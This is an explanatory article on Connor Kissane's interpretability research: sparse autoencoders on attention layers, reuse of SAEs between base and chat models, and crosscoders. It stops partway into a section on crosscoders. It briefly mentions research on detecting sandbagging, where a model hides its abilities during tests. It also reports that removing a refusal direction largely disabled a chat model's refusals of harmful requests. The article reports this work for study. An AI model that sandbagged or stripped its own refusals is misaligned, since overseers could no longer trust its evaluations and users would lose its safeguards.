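# Connor Kissane: career and research on sparse autoencoders

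## Who is Connor Kissane, and what does the research study?

Connor Kissane is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network's computations into algorithms a person can follow. Most of his published work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break down the numbers a language model computes internally into parts that people may be able to understand. In the winter of 2023–24 he took part in MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. By the end of 2025 he was publishing from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

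The attention work came first. In early 2024, Kissane and three co-authors reported in a forum post that SAEs work on an attention layer of a tiny language model. A second post extended the result to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers know well. In the full paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found readable features in models of up to two billion parameters.

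Kissane and co-authors published four shorter studies in the second half of 2024. One tested whether SAEs carry over between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model built from it. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) showed that base models already refuse some harmful requests. Another study was an open replication of the crosscoder, a model-comparison tool that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had described that October in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) examined SAEs that were trained on web text and handled refusal badly.

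The 2025 work is about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities in a test. Kissane co-authored *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which gave preliminary results in July, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a full paper published in December.

Very little of this research went through a formal venue. ML Anthology's *Kissane, Connor* entry lists only the attention paper, which appeared at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. The other 2024 studies are forum posts, and their authors labelled at least one an interim report. The posts didn't have to pass peer review, though that doesn't make them wrong.

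### Before MATS

Little is public about how Kissane entered the field. One public record is a set of worked solutions to a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher. The curriculum consists of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models, and Hilton warned that most newcomers would find it challenging, especially without a mentor. It had no standard answers, which another learner said made it hard to know whether a solution was correct. That learner, who spent about 134 hours on the course and skipped two of its nine topics, thanked "ckkissane" for solutions to refer to when stuck.

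The handle belongs to Kissane. It is part of the file name of the 2024 paper's GPT-2 Small attention SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. The code for the crosscoder study, *crosscoder model diff replication*, is under the same handle.

The other trace is the "Attention head wiki", a website Kissane put up in 2023. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Kissane and colleagues later cited the wiki for several kinds of head that researchers had already catalogued, such as the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated phrase as it went the first time. So Kissane was collecting what people knew about attention heads before the project that made him known in the field. It is unclear whether the curriculum solutions came before or after the wiki, because the other learner who thanked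 him didn't mention when they were written.

### MATS and the two-week sprint

MATS connects its fellows with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own projects. Cohorts now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected fellows can then continue for 6 to 12 months in London. The research phase lasted 10 weeks for the summer 2024 cohort, the one after Kissane's, which had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page.

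Kissane's mentor was Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast. Before the main research phase, Nanda's stream has a training phase that includes a two-week research sprint. The sprint also seems to be used to select participants. Arthur Conmy, who supervised the attention work with Nanda and has since become a MATS mentor, plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't end up working with, according to Conmy's MATS page.

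The attention work began as one of these sprints. In 2023 Anthropic showed that SAEs find readable features in a one-layer language model, but only in the part of the layer that isn't attention. Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, another MATS fellow, tried nearly the same method on an attention layer. It worked, and their second post described an ongoing effort to scale it up.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

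The models in these studies are all transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads that list and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. All the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations.

A typical layer adds to the residual stream in two steps. Attention heads first carry information between positions in the text, and then a component called the MLP processes each position by itself. For example, to predict "Anna" after "Anna and Tom locked up, and Tom handed the keys to", at least one attention head must bring the name forward from the start of the sentence, because nothing in the last token, "to", suggests it.

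GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Many of them do more than one job, and researchers call a head or neuron with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. A label like "the head that copies names" can therefore be true but leave out most of what the head does.

SAEs offer a way around this, because they don't take heads or neurons as the unit. An SAE learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If the vector is x, the SAE's version of it is

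x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and b is a constant offset. To compute each f, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A feature is inactive when its f is zero. The error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction does not capture.

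Training minimizes both the squared error between x and x̂ and a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of all the f values. The penalty makes the method useful. The SAE from the sprint had 16,384 features to describe a vector of only 512 numbers, so without a penalty it could rebuild the vector almost perfectly by switching on hundreds of features in some arbitrary mixture, and nobody would learn anything from the result. Because every active feature adds to the penalty, training favors features that each account for a lot when they are on. Researchers hope that such features match concepts, but training doesn't guarantee it.

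This work needed little hardware. Training the sprint's SAE on two billion tokens of web text and code took one night on a single graphics card.

### Two numbers for judging an SAE

A sparse autoencoder can fail by using too many features or by reconstructing the activations poorly. Kissane and colleagues used two measures from Anthropic's earlier work, one for each problem.

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. For the sprint's SAE it was about 12, so a typical token switched on a dozen features out of more than 16,000. (About 24% of the features never switched on at all. Researchers call these dead features, and they are wasted capacity.)

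The other measure, loss recovered, is about how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activations. Loss here is the model's average penalty for its predictions, and it rises as the model gives less probability to the token that really comes next. One measures it three times: with the model untouched, with the SAE's version spliced in, and with the activations replaced by zeros. Then

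loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 8.0, and using the SAE's reconstruction gives 4.0. The result is 1 − (4 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 1 − 1/5, or 80% recovered. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, and an SAE that always returned zeros would score 0%.

An 80% score overstates how good the SAE is. Loss is logarithmic, so at 3.0 the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and at 4.0 among about 55. The score also depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they had raised it to 13.0 in this example, the same SAE would have scored 90%, even though its own loss was still 4.0. Comparing percentages across layers or models is therefore risky, because a mediocre SAE can score well in a layer that the model relies on heavily.

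A heavier sparsity penalty lowers L0 but usually makes the reconstruction worse, so neither measure is very informative without the other. The sprint's SAE recovered about 87% of the loss with an L0 of 12. The SAE for Gemma-2B, a much larger Google model, did worse on both measures, recovering 75% with an L0 of 90, but the models are too different for a fair comparison.

Neither number measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Someone has to judge that by reading the texts that activate the feature, and a good deal of the work in the 2024 paper went into this.

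### Who did what

Kissane worked repeatedly with the same few people in 2024. MATS's entry for a paper by Kissane and colleagues lists Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Joseph Bloom, three of the five authors, as fellows. The paper gives their affiliation as "Independent" rather than a university or company. MATS and the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, supported parts of the research.

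Krzyzanowski held a MATS fellowship and worked on the joint papers and posts, but less is public about Krzyzanowski than about the others. Bloom was also one of Nanda's fellows. According to MATS, Bloom has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, wrote the SAE Lens software package and used to maintain TransformerLens, another standard tool for this kind of research. Conmy had also been through MATS, and has worked at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to MATS's site, Conmy is interested in automating interpretability and in finding circuits, the sets of components that together carry out one task inside a model.

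According to the contribution statement in the 2024 paper, Kissane and Krzyzanowski were the core contributors and share first authorship. Kissane trained and evaluated the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one per layer, and the SAE for GELU-2L, the two-layer model from the sprint. He also studied individual features in depth and carried out the two case studies that use the SAEs to explain model behaviour. One is about why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem to do the same job, and the other is about how the model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.

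Krzyzanowski inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by hand. The paper's estimate that at least 90% of them are polysemantic is based on this inspection. Krzyzanowski also wrote the rules for automatically detecting families of similar features, did some of the feature studies, and built the interactive tool for tracing circuits. Bloom, who was not an author of the two earlier posts, trained the Gemma-2B SAE. Conmy and Nanda supervised.

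Nanda came up with the idea for the project, which is normal for a mentoring programme and shouldn't count against Kissane. But it does make the experiments better evidence of Kissane's own research taste than the choice of question. The statement for the earlier GPT-2 Small post describes a similar division of work, in which Kissane trained the SAEs and found the new families of features, and Krzyzanowski handled automatic detection.

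### The AI Security Institute

Kissane next appears at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On its website, the institute attributes the July 2025 update by Bloom and colleagues to its White Box Control team and lists Kissane third of nine authors. The version on the Alignment Forum, where much of this research first appears, is dated 10 July 2025. According to AISI's *Why we're working on white box control*, the team studies ways to examine or change AI systems' internal activations to keep the systems from causing harm. Its first focus is sandbagging.

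The update lists its authors without job titles. The December 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues is firmer evidence that Kissane worked at the institute, because it marks each author's employer or institution and lists him there, eighth of thirteen authors. His job title, when he started and how he came to join are not public. Bloom co-authored both the update and the paper, and heads what the institute now calls Model Transparency, which Bloom describes as work on oversight, including auditing and the detection of scheming. Kissane's co-authorship with Bloom suggests that he may have worked in Bloom's group, but no source states who he reported to.

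The latest known record of Kissane's affiliation with the institute is from 8 December 2025. No known author list or profile from 2026 shows whether Kissane is still there.

Kissane has made no known public statement on AI risk or AI policy. The closest are passages in two co-authored papers. In the 2024 paper, he and four co-authors hope that interpretability will help people find errors in models and steer their behaviour. In the 2025 paper, he and twelve co-authors advise developers on how to deal with possible sandbagging. His comments under the refusal work are about technical matters, such as whether the base models had really never seen a chatbot's output.

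## What did sparse autoencoders reveal about attention layers?

Researchers have usually studied attention layers one head at a time. Kissane and colleagues instead trained SAEs on whole layers, then worked out which head each feature came from. They learned a good deal about what attention layers compute, but much less about why a head attends to one earlier word rather than another. Anthropic has since put a lot of work into that problem.

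### How the method works

For each token, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones. The head also computes a value vector, a short list of numbers, for each of those tokens and outputs the weighted average of these vectors. The layer then passes the outputs of all its heads through one linear map and adds the result to the residual stream.

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the heads' outputs just before that final map. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The team joined these end to end into a vector of 768 numbers and trained one SAE per layer on it. A separate SAE for each head would have missed any feature that several heads produce together. Training after the final map should find the same features, because the map is linear, but the map mixes the heads' outputs, which makes it harder to tell which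 head a feature came from.

A feature's direction is also 768 numbers long, so it splits into 12 slices, one per head. The length, or norm, of a slice is a rough measure of how much that head contributes to the feature. Dividing it by the total for all the heads gives the head's share:

share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖dₙ‖)

Suppose a layer has four heads and the norms are 6, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 10, so the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the feature belongs mostly to the first head.

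These shares come from the SAE's weights alone, so they are the same for every text. To find out what turned a feature on in a particular text, the team used direct feature attribution. A feature's activation comes from a weighted sum of the entries of the joined vector, so the team could calculate each head's part separately. They could also split each head's part by token, because a head's result is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. If a feature has an activation of 5, and 4.5 of that comes from the word "board" earlier in the text, the layer turned the feature on mostly by copying information from that word.

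The split by token works only if the attention weights are held fixed. That is reasonable for finding out what information a head moved, but it leaves out how the head computed those weights.

### Results on three models

The sprint's SAE covered the second attention layer of GELU-2L. The team sampled 50 features and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable, or about 31 of 38. For the full paper, two of its authors rated 30 live features from each SAE.

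| Model | Attention layers studied | L0 | Loss recovered | Live features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 of 2 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 80% on average (60% to 97%) |
| Gemma-2B | 1 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The raters had a fairly high bar: they wanted a clear pattern in all 20 of the texts that activated a feature most and in a random sample of weaker activations. But 30 features is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 83% for Gemma-2B and 41% to 77% for the worst layer of GPT-2 Small. Many of the differences between layers could therefore be noise. The 80% average for GPT-2 Small is more precise because it comes from 360 features.

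These intervals only cover sampling error, though, and the raters were judging their own SAEs. The results table also lacks a useful baseline, such as how often the raters would find a pattern in random directions. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the SAEs may have missed features that depend on text much further back.

Most of the features the team recognised carry information forward from earlier in the text. Some respond to a short stretch, such as a question that starts with "Which", and others to a general topic, such as pets. GPT-2 Small also has kinds of feature that the team did not find in the two-layer model, including one that predicts 17 after 16. Another predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half". This one is more surprising because the model has to combine the current word "and" with the number before it, which seems more suited to an MLP than to attention.

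### Checking one feature

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading, so the team examined a few features much more closely. The best example is a feature in GELU-2L that predicts "board" by induction, the behaviour that induction heads are named after. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature activates at the second "black", where "board" is likely to come next.

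Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that finds such cases and compared it with the feature. When the feature was strongly active, the rule nearly always matched it. At weak activations there were many mismatches, and the correlation over a million tokens was only 0.50. Some mismatches were looser repetitions that the rule was too strict to catch. The rule also found 68 cases in a million tokens where the feature was inactive. The team read all of them and thought "board" was a poor guess in each, often because the text had a stronger repetition of something else.

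They also tested two other explanations for the feature. On random repeated tokens, it was active only when "board" was due next, which suggests it doesn't respond to just any repetition. To check whether it turns on whenever the model expects "board", they wrote a sentence about a student running fingernails down a "chalk", where "board" is obvious without any repetition. The feature stayed off until they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

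Removing the feature made the model's predictions worse, and 82% of the total damage was on tokens where "board" came next. Direct feature attribution traced 94% of the variation in the feature's activation to head 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1, counting from zero), which was already known to be an induction head. When the feature activated strongly, almost all of this head's contribution came from earlier "board" tokens.

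So the interpretation of this feature is very well supported, at least when the feature is strongly active. The team picked it by hand, but they also found many others like it. Head 1.6 had a share of at least 60% in 586 features, and 450 of these passed an automatic test for the same behaviour with some other token. Only 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head passed the test.

The size of this family is also a problem. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and if induction needs a feature for each of them, an SAE has to be enormous to cover it. Or induction may be one behaviour that the SAE has split into hundreds of features. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) lean towards the second view in *HeadVis*, a study of individual heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE feature can only write in one direction, so a head that copies many different words has to appear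 as many features.

### How many jobs does a head have?

Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and looked for a common theme. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The rest had at least one feature that didn't fit, hence the estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic.

The estimated share of polysemantic heads would fall to 85% if another 8 heads, which had a clear theme with only one or two exceptions, were counted as single-purpose. Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other jobs among its lower-ranked features. But the labels can also make the figure too high. Kissane and colleagues labeled head 5.10 polysemantic because its top ten features track unrelated topics in the text, though tracking topics could equally be considered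 a single job.

The team confirmed the result for head 10.2 without using an SAE. The head's top features had suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of captions numbered "2/8", "5/8" and so on, and helps complete web addresses. They made a set of test texts for each task and switched off the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Switching off 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

Luger and colleagues found an even clearer case of a polysemantic head, one with several jobs, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This early head links the two halves of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776"), links the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text. They also re-examined a head that had seemed to exist for picking answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it more broadly found whatever content the model had marked as relevant, and their best guess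 is that it has only one job. Polysemantic heads are clearly real, but I would not put much weight on any exact percentage, since there is no settled way to count a head's jobs.

### Two induction heads in one layer

Two of GPT-2 Small's apparently redundant induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, are in layer 5. When Kissane looked at the top features for 5.1, they seemed to activate only if at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, whereas a basic induction head needs only one.

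The team again tested this idea without SAEs. They generated random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that came next the first time. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a one-token match and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one token.

Next they took real passages with a longer match and replaced one token, leaving only a one-token match. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The two heads clearly differ, and this would hold even if the features that suggested it were artefacts of the SAE. But this difference doesn't explain redundant induction heads in general, because earlier researchers had found the long-match behaviour in both of the induction heads they studied in a two-layer model.

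### The word "and"

The other case study covers indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Wang, Conmy and others had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice and pass on a "positional signal" about the first "Tom". Later heads use the signal to turn attention away from "Tom", and the last ones copy the remaining name. But Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the signal consisted of. It might have been the name's place in the sentence, or the distance between the two mentions.

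Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time at the second "Tom". Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three made a notable difference to the model's preference for the right name. All three were active on repeated words that had earlier appeared next to "and". This suggested that the signal is just whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

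To check, they ran the model on an altered sentence, copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "Tom", and pasted them into a run on the original sentence. They then measured how much of the preference for "Anna" remained, with 0% meaning no better than pasting in zeros. When they changed both names and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the preference remained. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

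That is good evidence against the older guesses about position and distance, but the claim that everything depends on the word "and" is a little too strong. The team tried five other replacements, and between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus") of the preference remained. If the signal depended on the literal word, replacing it with "plus" should have removed more of the preference. The model may be tracking whether two things are joined together, with "and" as the strongest cue. A related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or", which fits this reading.

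The team could not follow the rest of the process in the same detail. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions left performance on this task roughly intact in layers 1 to 6, but caused noticeable errors in layer 0 and from layer 7 on, where the later steps happen.

### Why does a head attend where it does?

Kissane and colleagues list what determines a head's attention weights among the things their work leaves unexplained, although they began to study it in an appendix. The weights depend on scores, and the head computes each score by comparing the residual stream at the current token with the residual stream at an earlier one. Writing both as sums of features turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of features. For one route through the name-picking process, eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in the scores over 100 prompts.

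In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Progress on Attention* that they too had trained SAEs on attention outputs and found the features broadly interpretable, including some for induction. This is valuable support for Kissane's basic result because it comes from a different team. But the Anthropic team was less enthusiastic about how useful the features were. In diagrams of how a model reaches an answer, the features were often ones the researchers could have guessed, and they didn't help explain how attention patterns form.

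Jermyn and colleagues preferred a different tool, the multitoken transcoder, which jointly learns what information moves and which heads carry it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes another alternative, which replaces the original heads with many small ones, only a few of which are active on any token. This design resembles an attention SAE on the output side, but each small head gets its activation by attending to earlier tokens.

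The biggest step came in July 2025, when *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) applied the idea of feature pairs much more widely. In one example, the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only in the part of those heads that determines where they attend, the model produced generic aunt names instead.

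Their method explains the attention scores better than it explains the final attention weights. Each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low, and finding such cases still takes manual work. They also chose SAEs trained on the residual stream over ones trained on attention outputs, because with the latter, errors build up from layer to layer.

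The problem was still open in May 2026. Luger and colleagues write that they don't yet know how to break an attention layer into simple parts the way they can with an MLP. For example, the head that links the two halves of a year does so strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They found this cut-off by testing one year after another, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown it.

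It is also uncertain how often several heads produce a feature together, the possibility that motivated joining their outputs. In GELU-2L, three heads each contributed sizeably to the feature for questions starting with "Which", but Kissane's team didn't consider this conclusive. Jermyn and colleagues found that if they tied each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence that heads share features. Luger and colleagues also suspect this happens, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

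### Use in Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind adopted the method for its public collections of SAEs. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the joined head outputs of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and cited Kissane's paper for the choice of where to train. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did the same for five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second collection on 19 December 2025.

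Conmy and Nanda co-wrote both Gemma Scope papers, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement. But it lets anyone examine attention features in models far larger than GPT-2 Small, where Kissane's team did most of its detailed work. Attention outputs may be hard to train SAEs on, however. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that, across several model families, they vary along far fewer dimensions than MLP outputs or the residual stream do, and treats this as a challenge for such methods.

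## Do features learned on a base model carry over to its chat model?

Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, and developers fine-tune the same base model many times. If every fine-tuned version needs a new SAE, most will never get one. In July 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda therefore tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat model built from it. It did for two of the three pairs they tried, and later work mostly agrees, though there is some dispute about the reason.

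That October the same four researchers studied what chat training adds. They found a few hundred features that seemed to exist in only one of the two models. This result has held up less well, because the method used to learn the features can make a shared feature look like a new one.

### Swapping SAEs

The three pairs were Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat version. For every model, the team trained an SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, using the Pile, a large public text collection. They spliced each SAE into its own model and then into the other model of the pair, and measured the loss on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text. Kissane ran all the experiments and trained the SAEs for Mistral and Qwen, while Krzyzanowski trained the ones for Gemma.

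| Model | Normal loss | Loss with its own SAE (L0) | Loss with the other model's SAE (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 1.51 | 1.63 (95) | 1.79 (72) |
| Mistral-7B chat | 1.70 | 1.78 (101) | 1.80 (126) |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | 2.29 | 2.65 (22) | 2.67 (44) |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 2.99 | 3.42 (27) | 3.23 (18) |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 2.11 | 2.56 (39) | 98.30 (6,928) |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 3.13 | 3.19 (60) | 10.12 (219) |

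In Mistral's chat model, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.10, close to the 0.08 from the chat model's own SAE, but it used 25 more features per token. The base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss and the chat SAE 99.01%. These percentages make both SAEs look better than they are, because they are measured against zeroing the whole residual stream, which is very damaging. The swap worked less well in the other direction, where the chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE did.

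On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE beat the chat model's own SAE on loss, even though it captured less of the variation in the activations (59% against 76%). One likely reason is that chat training had made Qwen worse at predicting ordinary text, and the base SAE pulled the activations back towards those of the base model. If so, an SAE can get a better loss on ordinary text by erasing what chat training added, which a safety researcher may want to study.

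The team also tested the Mistral SAEs on the chat model's responses to about 50 instructions. The model's loss on these responses was normally 0.16, and it rose to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE. The base SAE again did almost as well as the chat SAE, but the chat SAE was a fairly weak comparison because it had also been trained only on the Pile.

### Where the swap failed

The figures in the table exclude unusually large activations. These made up less than 1% of activations in every model, and most came from the special token marking the start of a text, though in Mistral some also came from line breaks. An SAE trained on one model reconstructs the other model's unusually large activations very badly, and the errors can build up through the rest of the network. The base SAE captured 61% of the variation in Mistral's chat model without these activations, but only 32% with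 them included.

The team solved this problem by training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens' worth of activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With the large activations included, the adjusted SAE raised the loss by 0.11, close to the 0.08 of the one trained from scratch, and had a lower L0 (86 against 101). The same approach worked for Qwen with 2.5 million tokens. For anyone with limited compute, this is probably the study's most useful result, although the team didn't check whether people could still interpret the adjusted features.

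Transfer failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, as the table shows. Tom Lieberum had found that the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than is usual for a fine-tuned model, and Kissane's team attributed the failure to this difference. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single pair of models.

Kutsyk and colleagues tested other fine-tuned models in a course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, and also found that SAEs transferred to some but not others. An SAE for base Mistral-7B worked almost as well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, raising the loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 on the base model. An SAE for Gemma v1 2B failed on a version fine-tuned to write Python, raising the loss by 4.21, compared with 0.51 on the base model.

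Kutsyk and colleagues also compared the activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. This supports the view of Kissane's team that SAEs carry over when the activations stay similar, and it suggests a check that takes little compute to run before reusing one. But these are only two cases, and the Gemma one adds little, since the Python version was built from a Gemma chat model. They also ran all their tests on the SAEs' original training text, so they didn't find out how well the SAEs work on mathematics or code.

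In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) extended SAE reuse to models of different sizes. A small model's SAE doesn't fit a larger model because their residual streams have different dimensions. So they learned an affine map between the streams (multiply by a matrix, then add a constant) and used it to convert the SAE's weights. Starting from the converted SAE cut the compute needed to train one for the larger model by about 50%. This supports reusing SAEs to save compute, but it is little evidence about fine-tuning. It also relies on a weaker kind of similarity between models, because it needs a learned map, while Kissane's team swapped SAEs without one.

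### Similar activations or familiar concepts?

Kissane's team concluded from the transfer study that researchers can often use a base model's SAE on its chat model, and that the two models' residual streams are often extremely similar. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) support the first conclusion but argue that this similarity doesn't fully explain why the SAEs transfer.

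They trained base SAEs for six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Moving from web text to chat text added about 5% to the variation that the SAEs failed to explain, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat model and on real conversations. They did well on what was a harder test than the one in 2024, but the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, and the gap might have been wider if they had had more. The base SAEs transferred well to both Gemma 2 chat models, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with one release of Gemma than with the whole family.

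Changing the text mattered more than changing the model. This fits with *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, in which Kissane and co-authors kept the model fixed and varied the training text.

To test the similarity explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat model on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. Even on these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error.

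Galichin and colleagues then compared which features were active in the two models. They divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one, and got a ratio between 0.1 and 0.5. For example, if 100 features were active in each model and 50 of them were the same, 150 would be active in at least one, and the ratio would be about 0.33. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift.

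So the chat model can differ from the base model and still be describable with the base model's features. But the activations had a similarity of 0.9 or more on at least 83% of tokens, so similarity still explains much of why SAEs transfer. The low overlap is also less striking because Galichin and colleagues measured it only on tokens they had selected for being different.

Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, a single direction in a model's activations that largely determines whether it declines a request. Galichin and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through the chat model and took the 64 base SAE features that responded most strongly to the harmful ones. They combined these features to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, and did the same with 64 features chosen using the base model's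 activations. Only 5 features were in both sets.

The approximation from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of just 0.51 with the real direction, but it worked surprisingly well. Removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the real direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the approximation from the base model's list left about 70% of responses to harmful requests safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5% of harmless requests.

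This is good evidence that a chat model's refusals can be controlled using features that an SAE learned from the base model alone, but weaker evidence that chat training added nothing new. A cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and a base SAE cannot represent the rest. Galichin and colleagues also treat refusal as absent from base models, which Kissane disputes in his own work on refusal.

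### How a crosscoder compares two models

An SAE trained on a base model can describe the chat model only with features it learned from the base model. To find features that fine-tuning created or removed, researchers need a tool that learns from both models. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder partly for this purpose. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file.

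For each token, one runs the same text through both models and joins the two activation vectors end to end. The crosscoder computes a single set of feature activations from the joined vector, but each feature has two directions, u for the base model and v for the chat model. Leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions are

x̂(base) = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₙuₙ

x̂(chat) = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

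The sparsity penalty for each feature is f × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), so a direction costs more the longer it is. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, training shrinks u towards zero to save on the penalty. The relative lengths of u and v should therefore show which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

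score = ½ × (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖))

A feature whose two directions are equally long scores 0.5. If u has length 0.1 and v has length 2, the score is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2), or about 0.98. Minder and colleagues count features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

Anthropic had tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a million features. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific features, and outsiders couldn't examine them because Claude's weights are not public.

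### The open replication

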